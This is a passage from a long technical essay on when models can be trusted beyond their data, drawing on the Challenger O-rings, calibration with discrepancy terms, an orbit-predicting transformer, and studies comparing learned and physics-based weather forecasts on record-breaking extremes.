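Selecting models by performance alone is a risky alternative. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which this sometimes gave a worse average than choosing models at random, because it ignored how similar the chosen models were. According to *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), averaging should likewise help most when the candidates are dissimilar.

Reweighting cannot correct an error that every model family shares. *Climate models struggle to simulate observed North Pacific jet trends* (Patterson and O'Reilly, 2025) found that the winter jet stream over the North Pacific moved north faster between 1979 and 2023 than in any of the coupled climate models studied. Errors in simulated tropical sea temperatures explain part of the gap. A small minority of simulations that used the observed sea temperatures matched the observed trend, so chance may also have contributed. According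 to *Confronting climate models with observations*, a summary of a 2025 review, climate models have captured many warming trends and the increase in intense downpours, but often misrepresent long-term changes in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean.

Climate scientists found these errors because they eventually had observations to check against. The barrier engineers have no observations of late closures, and models from ten separate firms might all use the same faulty formula for gate friction and predict that a late closure is safe. An engineer might still find the fault by examining the formula.

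## When knowledge of mechanism justifies extrapolation

A mechanistic model represents the parts and causes that produce an outcome, while a phenomenological model describes only the pattern in the data. The barrier engineers would have a phenomenological model if they fit a curve to recorded closing times at different current speeds, and a mechanistic one if they calculated the closing time from the motor's thrust, the friction in the gate's guides and the force of the water. Both might match the 10,000 cycles equally well, but the engineers may have better reasons to trust the mechanistic model's prediction for a stronger current. Its formula for friction describes part of how the gate works, so they can test it without waiting for a late closure.

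### Kepler, Newton and a neural network

Planetary motion has well-known models of both kinds. Kepler found that T² = a³, where T is a planet's year in Earth years and a is its distance from the sun in multiples of Earth's distance. Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², combined with his laws of motion, gives T² = a³/M, where M is the star's mass relative to the sun's.

In our solar system M is 1, so the two formulas agree and observations of the planets' years could hardly distinguish them. But for a planet at Earth's distance from a star with twice the sun's mass, Kepler's formula still gives a year of 12 months, while Newton's gives the right answer, about 8.5 months. Newton's formula includes the star's mass as a separate quantity, so an astronomer who has measured it can put in the new value.

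Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. For systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. It predicted the other forces poorly, although a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples to predict them well.

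They used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best reproduces a set of numbers, to find out what rule the network was following. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

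That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contain little information about it. Missing information doesn't easily explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong, since the network had the coordinates of the planets and the sun. At the least, predicting orbits almost perfectly was no evidence that the network could calculate forces.

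### Four premises

To extrapolate from a mechanism, the barrier engineers need four premises:

1. The parts keep their behaviour in the new regime.
2. The engineers can measure the parts' parameters separately, without tuning them to the outcome.
3. No part missing from the model becomes important.
4. The model combines the parts correctly.

Suppose the current is twice as fast during a late closure as during an early one, and the water's force on the gate grows with the square of the speed, so the force is four times as great. If overcoming friction takes 20% of the motor's thrust in an early closure, it should take 80% in a late one, and the gate will close. But if the heavier load also raises the bearings' coefficient of friction by 30%, overcoming friction will take 104% of the thrust and the gate will jam.

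The engineers can investigate most of this without a late closure.

| Premise | Evidence available without a late closure |
|---|---|
| Parts keep their behaviour | Load a bearing in a workshop to four times its usual force and measure the friction |
| Parameters measured separately | Measure the motor's thrust and the gate's dimensions directly |
| No new part becomes important | Only indirect evidence, from inspections, similar barriers and experts' attempts to think of one |
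| Parts combined correctly | Predict early closures from the separate measurements, and test a scale model |

Mechanistic knowledge helps most when conditions are new for the whole system but not for its parts. Nobody has closed this gate late, but engineers can test a bearing in a workshop under the load that a late closure would cause. A formal proof that a world model is a sound abstraction of physical law could also support the last premise, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank such a proof above an expert audit. Even with a proof, the engineers would still need the right parameters and a complete list of parts.

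That list is the hardest thing to check, because a faster current might also carry logs into the guides or make the gate vibrate, and no bearing test would reveal either. Even a visible error may not show which premise has failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers suspected an unseen planet and found Neptune. They later looked for another planet to explain an error in Mercury's predicted path, but it didn't exist. The error arose because Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong, as Einstein's theory later showed.

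### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, were meant to seal. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31 °F (−1 °C). In the 23 earlier launches with usable records, joint temperatures had ranged from 53 to 81 °F.

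The night before, people at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the discussion by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). A plot used in the discussion showed only the seven launches in which heat had damaged O-rings. The launch at 53 °F had the most damaged rings, but the one at 75 °F came second, so the points formed a U shape. Some participants wanted to wait for warmer weather, but others concluded from this shape that the record showed no evidence of a temperature effect. But the plot left out the 16 launches without damage, all at 66 °F or warmer. O-rings had been damaged in all four launches below 65 °F and in only three of the 19 above it.

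Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, fits a logistic curve to all 23 launches:

log[p/(1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156t,

where p is the probability of damage to any one of the six primary O-rings and t is the temperature in °F. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12%. He then repeats the fit without an unusual launch at 75 °F, in which gas had blown past two rings without eroding them, and again without two damaged launches at 70 °F.

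| Launches in the fit | Damage probability per O-ring at 53 °F | At 31 °F |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 26% | 82% |
| Without the unusual launch at 75 °F | 33% | 96% |
| Also without two launches at 70 °F | 39% | 99.7% |

These estimates were ample reason to delay the launch, but they are much less certain than they look. Simonoff's published output implies a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 99% for the 82% estimate. Even that interval assumes that the same curve holds below 53 °F. A curve that was identical down to 53 °F and then levelled off would fit the 23 launches equally well, because none of them was colder.

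A damaged O-ring also doesn't necessarily destroy a shuttle. National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* illustrates how to estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive failures. It puts the probability that the primary ring erodes at 31 °F at 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Gas had blown past the primary ring in seven of 24 earlier cases of erosion, and had then eroded the secondary ring in two of those seven. If an eroded secondary ring fails with probability q, and such a failure destroys the shuttle, the risk per joint is

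0.95 × (7/24) × (2/7) × q ≈ 0.079q,

and the risk for six joints is 1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶. This is 11% if q is 0.25 and 39% if q is 1. No secondary ring had ever failed in flight, so the record contained very little information about q. The analysis also assumed that the two middle fractions, which came mostly from warmer launches, would be the same at 31 °F. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated a catastrophic risk of at least 13% at 31 °F, compared with about 2% at 60 °F.

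### What tests of cold rubber added

Tests of the O-ring rubber could explain the danger of cold suggested by the flight data. When a booster ignites, the pressure bends the joint and widens the gap that the O-rings have to seal, by up to 0.029 inches in about 0.6 seconds. A compressed ring has to spring back fast enough to fill the gap, or the gas has to push it into place. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that a ring at 75 °F was five times as responsive as one at 30 °F.

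Engineers also built small-scale joints and tested them at different temperatures. With an initial gap of 0.004 inches, the rings did not seal at 25 °F, were unreliable at 40 to 50 °F, and sealed consistently only at 55 °F. With a 0.020-inch initial gap, they sealed in most tests even at 25 °F. A tight gap squeezed the ring against the walls of its groove, so gas could not get behind it and push it into place. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 28 °F and probably had an average gap of 0.004 inches. A U.S. House of Representatives report also attributes the failure to the combination of a narrow gap and stiff rubber.

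Besides extending the temperature curve, the tests revealed a second variable, the initial gap, which Simonoff's curve leaves out. They also supported the idea that a new factor, ice, had become important, because joints with ice in them failed to seal in some tests. Challenger's joints were below freezing and might have contained ice, since the shuttle had stood on the pad through about seven inches of rain and workers had found water in the joints of an earlier shuttle. No earlier joint had been close to freezing at launch, so no analysis of the flight temperatures could have estimated the effect of ice.

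The gaps in the small-scale joints were uniform all the way round, unlike those in a real booster, and the Commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty in applying some of the results at full size. Most of this testing also came after the accident. A Thiokol engineer's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, describes growing concern in 1985 after early tests at 50 °F. A presentation to NASA that August, also reproduced there, reported that a ring at that temperature kept contact when engineers eased its compression by 0.010 inches, but this covered only the first 0.17 seconds of ignition. Engineers could have taken measurements at 31 °F with a freezer and a test rig, without risking a crew.

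### A machine whose model leaves out friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) used a much simpler example to study what happens when a mechanistic model omits something. A machine turns effort x into work y. Its model is y = θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction. The real machine loses some work to friction, and *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives its true output as

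y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The true efficiency is therefore 0.65. Suppose engineers take 31 evenly spaced readings at efforts between 0.2 and 4, with measurement errors of about 0.01. The best-fitting efficiency is about 0.565, with a standard error below 0.001, so the estimate is wrong by far more than its standard error suggests. More readings would shrink the standard error but wouldn't correct the estimate. At an effort of 6, the fitted model predicts 3.4 units of work, but the machine delivers 3.0.

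If the engineers measured the efficiency separately and used the correct value of 0.65, the prediction would worsen to 3.9. The fitted value had accounted for some of the friction, much as the spread of angles in the first golf model had accounted for errors in distance. Accurate parameters therefore help only if the model includes the other important parts.

The usual remedy, which Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001, is to add a discrepancy term:

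y = θx + δ(x) + measurement error.

Here δ is an unknown smooth function, and the analyst starts with a prior over its possible shapes. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends such a term when the errors left after fitting follow a smooth pattern. They do in this example, since the fitted line is about 0.05 too low at an effort of 2 and 0.09 too high at an effort of 4. But if all the readings came from efforts between 0.2 and 0.5, the pattern would be far smaller than the measurement errors. The model would probably pass its checks, and it would predict about 3.8 at an effort of 6.

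Adding δ increases the uncertainty about θ, but the data can't determine both, because for almost any value of θ some smooth δ makes up the difference. Predictions between the readings are still good, since they depend only on the sum of the model's output and δ. Beyond the readings, a standard prior lets δ drift back towards zero, and the prediction returns to that of a machine without friction.

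According to *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan concluded that recovering the physical parameter and extrapolating reliably both require meaningful information about the discrepancy. In the machine example, an engineer might know that the machine loses almost nothing to friction at very low effort and increasingly more as effort rises. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports that a prior with such information performs well, but that the strong conditions it places on the slope of the discrepancy δ are hard to obtain. An engineer who knew that much about friction could perhaps have included it in the model from the start.

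Data from similar machines can help estimate the parameters. In a toy example in *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), ignoring the discrepancy again gave biased and overconfident estimates. Linking the discrepancies of several similar systems reduced the uncertainty by an average of 70%. But if similar gates had all closed early, their records would be of little use for estimating the barrier's friction in late closures.

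### Confining the doubt to uncertain submodels

A discrepancy term attached to the output also has to be learned from records of that output. The engineers have recorded closing times but no recorded floods, so they can learn a correction for closing times but not for the flood probability. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by putting the correction in the part of the model where the error arises.

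Their method applies to models that combine a trusted law with less reliable submodels. They write the law as

R(u, τ; r) = 0,

where u is the state of the system, r describes the conditions, and τ is something the law needs but doesn't provide. For a moving gate, the law might be Newton's second law and τ the friction. The modeller replaces τ with a submodel plus a term for its error, τₘ + εₘ. Both the observed quantity y and the quantity to be predicted, q, then depend on that same sum:

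y = Y(u, τₘ + εₘ; r) and q = Q(u, τₘ + εₘ; r).

Data on y therefore provide information about εₘ and, through the law, about q. Oliver and colleagues require that each submodel operate only within its tested range. This can still allow extrapolation for the whole system. For example, a building may face a load that no building like it has faced, while its steel stretches no further than samples have stretched in a laboratory.

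The modeller first calibrates the submodels and their error terms, then checks whether all the available data are plausible under the calibrated model. In the last step, predictive assessment, the modeller checks whether the predicted quantity q depends on anything the data did not test, and whether any submodel is being used outside its range. Oliver and colleagues recommend many cheap experiments on single parts and a few on systems close to the real one, where unexpected effects could appear.

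### A warm damper

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows motion by pushing against a fluid. They have position readings for weights with masses of 1 and 2, and want to predict the highest speed of a weight with a mass of 5. Newton's second law is the trusted part. The submodels assume that the spring's force is proportional to position and the damper's to speed:

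mẍ = −kx − cẋ.

In the simulated reality, the damper warms up as it works and its fluid gets thinner, so the damping coefficient c changes over time. The extrapolations the modellers can justify depend on what they know about this process.

If they trust the damper model and fit a single value of c to the data for mass 1, the fitted model fails even on those data. Several readings have plausibility scores of about one in a million or less under it. The errors are small compared with the movement of the weight, but there is no way to tell from the model how large they would be at a mass of 5.

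Suppose the modellers suspect the damper but don't know what is wrong with it. They could let c vary at random by enough to cover the data. Oliver and colleagues argue that this would not justify extrapolating, because without a hypothesis about the cause, nobody can say how the variation depends on mass.

Finally, suppose someone notices that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight should lose energy more slowly, which would heat the fluid less and make c vary less. If so, a model calibrated on mass 1 should overestimate the uncertainty at larger masses, which is an error on the safe side. The modellers can test this by recalibrating on mass 2. The standard deviation of c falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected, and the true highest speed at mass 5 is well within the predicted range.

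Noticing the heat changes neither the equations nor the readings. It justifies the extrapolation because it suggests a mechanism with a consequence the modellers can check. The check is still fairly weak, since one comparison between masses 1 and 2 has to support a prediction at 5. Oliver and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot detect an unrecognised phenomenon that affects the prediction but not the observations. Even if a bearing test gave the barrier engineers a well-tested friction submodel, they could still miss the logs.

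### When a statistical model does as well

Many models that look mechanistic include parts that only describe observed patterns. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* distinguishes physical parameters, which have a scientific meaning, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. Climate models use physical laws for the large-scale movement of air, but approximate clouds that are too small to simulate directly. If modellers tune such an approximation to past climate, the physical laws in the rest of the model don't guarantee that it will hold in a warmer climate.

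Knowledge of mechanism may also add little when the new cases resemble the old ones. Reich and colleagues (2019) compared 22 models for forecasting seasonal flu in the United States over seven seasons. Statistical models did about as well as models that simulated transmission, or slightly better. Forecasting an ordinary flu season a few weeks ahead requires little extrapolation, and the transmission models had to infer much of what they needed from the same case counts the statistical models used. The comparison is weaker evidence about how the two kinds of model would perform with a new virus or a new vaccination policy. Weather forecasting allows a more direct test on extreme events, since learned models compete with physical ones in that field.

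Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, argues that people should judge a model by its adequacy for a particular purpose. On this view, a statistical flu model can be the better choice for planning next month's hospital staffing but not for predicting the effect of closing schools. Oliver and colleagues similarly assess whether a prediction is valid and reject the idea that a model is valid in general.

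The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that researchers can justify applying a mechanism found in one population to another by comparing only the stages where important differences are likely. This is meant to avoid a circularity, since researchers who had to study the whole mechanism in the new population first would have no need to extrapolate. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Humans are more like rats at the stages where rats and mice process the poison differently, which is a reason to expect that it causes cancer in humans too.

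Using Steel's approach, the barrier's engineers would concentrate on whatever a stronger current changes, such as the load on the bearings, rather than on things like the wiring of the gauges. But they have to know where the important differences are likely to be. Suppose tests convince them that the bearings will cope, but they think there is a 1% chance that the current introduces something their model omits. They could ignore that possibility when predicting ordinary closing times, but not in a safety proof, because a 1% probability for model D, in which a late closure occasionally jams a gate, was already enough to exceed the flood limit.

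## Learned and physics-based weather models on events beyond the record

Weather forecasters now run mechanistic models and learned statistical models side by side, so researchers can compare the two on weather more extreme than anything in the learned models' training data.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

To make a physics-based forecast, a weather centre first estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with its previous forecast. A supercomputer then solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step through time on a three-dimensional grid. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has grid points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. Like climate models, HRES only approximates the effects of clouds. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states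 to show how uncertain the outcome is.

A learned forecast usually begins with the same kind of estimate but uses a neural network instead of the equations. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state six or twelve hours later, and repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. Developers train most of these networks on the years since 1979 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. As Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, the learned model GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. GenCast, which produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

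These scores average over all the days in the test period, most of which are ordinary. Weather models can also be given a much harder test, because new records keep occurring after the training data end and the outcomes are known within days. Researchers can also delete a kind of event from the data, train a new network and test it on the deleted events. Messori and colleagues describe an early example by Scher and Messori (2019), who used the Lorenz system, three simple equations with chaotic behaviour. A neural network trained on the system's whole range reproduced it almost perfectly, but a network trained without part of that range did very badly in the missing part.

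### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues applied this method to hurricanes and typhoons in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, the first leading learned weather model that outsiders could train. They made five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each from different random seeds, 25 in all.

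The stronger a tropical cyclone is, the lower the air pressure at its centre. One training set left out every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. This exclusion removed a quarter of the data, so another set left out as many samples at random but kept the strong storms. The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

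| Training data | Samples left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter, none of them with a strong storm | About the same |
| No strong storms | The quarter with a strong storm anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Those with a strong storm in that ocean | Often well below 970 hPa in that ocean |
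| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Those with a strong storm in that ocean | Often well below 970 hPa in that ocean |

Without strong storms in the training data, the forecast storms intensified normally for about a day, then almost stopped intensifying as the pressure approached 988 hPa. Storms that were already stronger than that at the start of the forecast weakened. These five networks produced 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, and every one kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days, but Lee became a Category 5 storm. An engineer who relied on disagreement within an ensemble as a warning would have had no warning, because Lee stayed much weaker in all 255 forecasts.

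The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. These networks resemble model A in the barrier example, except that the researchers knew what was missing from the data.

The restricted training set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but they did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were much more useful. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast three of the 13 western Pacific test storms about as well as the networks trained on everything.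 They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f the strength of the Coriolis effect, which comes from the Earth's rotation. The left-hand side is the inward push of the pressure, which balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the right. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the training data included strong storms. The successful networks had therefore not succeeded by learning the balance, much as the orbit-predicting transformer had matched the planets'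 positions without Newton's law. Forcing a network to obey the balance might not help it with unfamiliar storms.

The experiment covers one network and one kind of event, partly because training a single copy took about a week on four processors. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in essentially the same way, but they did not test this. If they are right, the limitation also affects learned climate emulators, which can simulate thousands of years of weather with little computation. If an emulator learned from 40 years of data without a once-in-1,000-years storm, its simulation may contain no reliable information about such storms, including their frequency, however long it runs.

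### Extrapolation and translocation in Dubai

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the city's airport received 144 mm of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the rain around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the learned models' training data was 33 mm.

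Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast the event well. Five days ahead, both predicted peaks above 50 mm. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

A network could forecast an unprecedented local event by extrapolation or by translocation. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events in the same place and correctly predicting a stronger one. Translocation means learning from events elsewhere that are at least as strong and work the same way. Sun and colleagues attribute the success in Dubai to translocation. The storm was an ordinary type of mid-latitude cyclone, and the training data contained many such cyclones with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

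The wind and the humidity near Dubai were each within their local ranges, but the amount of moisture the wind carried north was far outside anything recorded there. Comparing each input with its recorded minimum and maximum would have missed this. The combination had been recorded elsewhere in the hemisphere.

They also found that the networks' rainfall forecast for Dubai depended on conditions as far away as the eastern Atlantic and eastern Pacific. This makes learning from distant storms possible but does not prove that it happened. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms from other regions would be the conclusive test, but it would cost too much. They instead fine-tuned existing networks on altered data and interpreted the results as further support for translocation.

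The researchers found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated. Its training data included similar cyclones with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, yet for five later storms with around 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the problem is that a forecast that puts a downpour slightly in the wrong place is penalised both where it predicted rain and where the rain fell, so training favours smooth forecasts with low peaks. The researchers acknowledge that this blurring could have hidden some ability to extrapolate. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the event does not show which kind of model is better.

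### A year of broken records

Case studies like this one depend heavily on which event the researchers pick. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead collected every case over land outside Antarctica in which the weather of 2020 broke the local ERA5 record for 1979 to 2017. They defined a separate record for each calendar month in each quarter-degree grid cell. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

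Across all weather, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and a third, Pangu-Weather, had smaller errors for wind but not for temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at nearly all ranges, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were usually not extreme enough. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were capped near the old local maximum. HRES's error hardly changed with the margin for cold records, and it underestimated large heat and wind margins much less than the learned models did. Messori and colleagues describe a similar finding for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, in which HRES had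 smaller short-range errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but not in ordinary summers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES and GraphCast on cases in which both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This avoided the forecaster's dilemma, which favours models that exaggerate. HRES was still more accurate.

They also found positive correlations between the learned models' predictions of where and when records would be broken. They conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. If so, agreement between learned models would be less reassuring. But a positive correlation is weak evidence of shared errors, because any two forecasts that often predict records correctly will be correlated, even if their errors are unrelated.

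Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a failure to extrapolate, but that cannot be the whole explanation. GraphCast's developers fine-tuned its operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the records of 2020, and this version still did worse on those records than HRES. The Dubai study similarly found that GraphCast underestimated heavy rain within the range of its training data. Some of the weakness may therefore apply to rare events in general, including those in the training data.

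### Forecasting an average

Two groups of statisticians and climate scientists replied that the comparison was unfair. GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather each produce a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error or a similar measure. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one way the weather could develop.

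Suppose a heatwave has a 30% chance of reaching a city on Friday. If it arrives, the temperature will be 40 °C, and if not, 30 °C. The average is 33 °C. If the city's record is 38 °C, a network that outputs the average will not forecast a record, even if that average is based on the correct probabilities. A simulation drawn at random from the possible outcomes will forecast a record 30% of the time.

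*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compares models after turning each single forecast into a probability distribution, based on what happened when the model gave similar forecasts. If the temperature usually reaches 39 °C when a model forecasts 36 °C, the method turns a forecast of 36 °C into a distribution around 39 °C. After this correction, the learned models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, gave more information about extremes than the physics-based HRES in most settings, including at thresholds set by past records.

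This shows that a muted forecast can still contain useful information. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same year of outcomes they tested it on, so the record-breaking days helped determine the correction. Someone forecasting an unprecedented event has no such days to learn from. A correction fitted only to earlier years would give zero probability to any temperature above the highest one in those years.

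Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They argue that the difference between an average and a single simulation explains at least some of the reported weakness of learned models. That difference does explain why those models predicted too few records, but not why HRES was more accurate when records occurred. In the example, on Fridays when the heatwave arrives, the average is always 7 degrees too low. The simulation is right 30% of the time and 10 degrees too low otherwise, so its mean error is the same, but its root mean square error is larger, at 8.4 degrees.

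HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. In the data that Wessel and colleagues used, it predicted higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of records, whereas a simulation picked at random would do so about half the time. Its finer grid may have given it better information, or it may tend to predict higher temperatures in general. Zhang and colleagues also found the largest gap at short range, where averaging matters least because the possible outcomes are close together.

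### Record heat in 2022

The new comparison is stronger evidence than the argument about averages. Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, using the operational version of GenCast, called WeatherGen, and a newer learned ensemble, WeatherNext 2. They compared both with ECMWF's ensemble, with and without a statistical correction. The correction replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

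a + bm + seasonal terms and γ + δs²,

where m and s² are the ensemble's own mean and variance. They estimated the other quantities for each place from forecasts made in 2018 and 2019.

The table gives the main results for records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't. The first and last columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

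| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble | Records above every ensemble member | Observed records divided by forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

The physics ensemble missed many records completely, but the correction reduced its misses to about the level of the learned models. Much of the problem was therefore that its forecasts were biased and too close together, and two years of past forecasts were enough to reduce these faults. However, the corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The learned models had better overall scores and were well calibrated for the frequency and severity of records. In the wider literature that Messori and colleagues reviewed,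 combinations of physics and machine learning gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements.

These results depend on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting states of HRES, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, the two learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. But a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 came out clearly ahead when judged against ERA5 in 2020. Learned models apparently do best against the dataset whose peculiarities they have learned.

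Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. Between 50% and 52% of the records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Even the learned ensembles therefore missed about half of the records, though a forecast for a grid cell more than 20 km across cannot capture every local peak.

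The study covers one variable in one year. Wessel and colleagues say that the learned models may still be limited in how well they extrapolate, but that any such limits did not make the models' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics ensemble.

### The path and strength of cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For 2025 they used the operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both also predicted the location of the strongest winds more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble.

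Both learned models underestimated the peak wind for much of the forecast, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. ERA5 is a likely source of this error because its cyclones have winds that are too weak. After training both models on ERA5, the developers had fine-tuned them on HRES's starting states, which have stronger winds, but the forecast storms still resembled those in ERA5. The learned ensembles also had calibration errors.

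The models had nevertheless learned how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. A model can therefore reproduce the relationship between two variables well and still get their extremes wrong.

### How new the events were

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different kinds of novelty. In the two global studies, a heat record is a temperature that a grid cell had not previously reached in that calendar month. A record for March in Germany may be ordinary for May, or for March in southern Spain, and the training data contain many examples of both. If learned models can transfer what they learn between places and seasons, they can forecast many local records without extrapolating. Sun and colleagues removed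 strong tropical cyclones in every ocean from the training data, so their model had no comparable storms to learn from.

The learned ensembles' success with record heat is therefore compatible with FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 storms. It shows that these models can handle many tail events, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a kind of event absent from the training data for every region. The 2025 cyclone tests do not measure this either, because the training data included strong cyclones. None of these studies retrained a learned ensemble without a whole class of event. Zhang and colleagues think ensembles are likely to have similar trouble with extrapolation because they learn from the same historical data.

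HRES's results on record-breaking events are some evidence that physical equations remain reliable at values beyond the local record. They do not show how a physics-based model would perform if its equations left out a process that the weather depended on, or if its approximations for clouds stopped working.

Removing a class of event from the training data comes closest to testing an unobserved regime, and it shows that a learned model can pass the ordinary checks and still fail badly on the events removed. Even this test may be too easy, because a Category 5 storm works in much the same way as the weaker storms left in the data, whereas closing the barrier's gates late could cause a jam that does not occur even in a milder form during early closures. If other barriers had closed late against strong currents, a model trained on all their records might apply what it learned to this one. Otherwise,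 its forecasts for late closures could be as wrong as those for Hurricane Lee. The engineers could test how well a model extrapolates to higher water by withholding their highest recorded levels, but they cannot test late closures this way because they have no records of any.

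## Gathering evidence where ordinary data are missing

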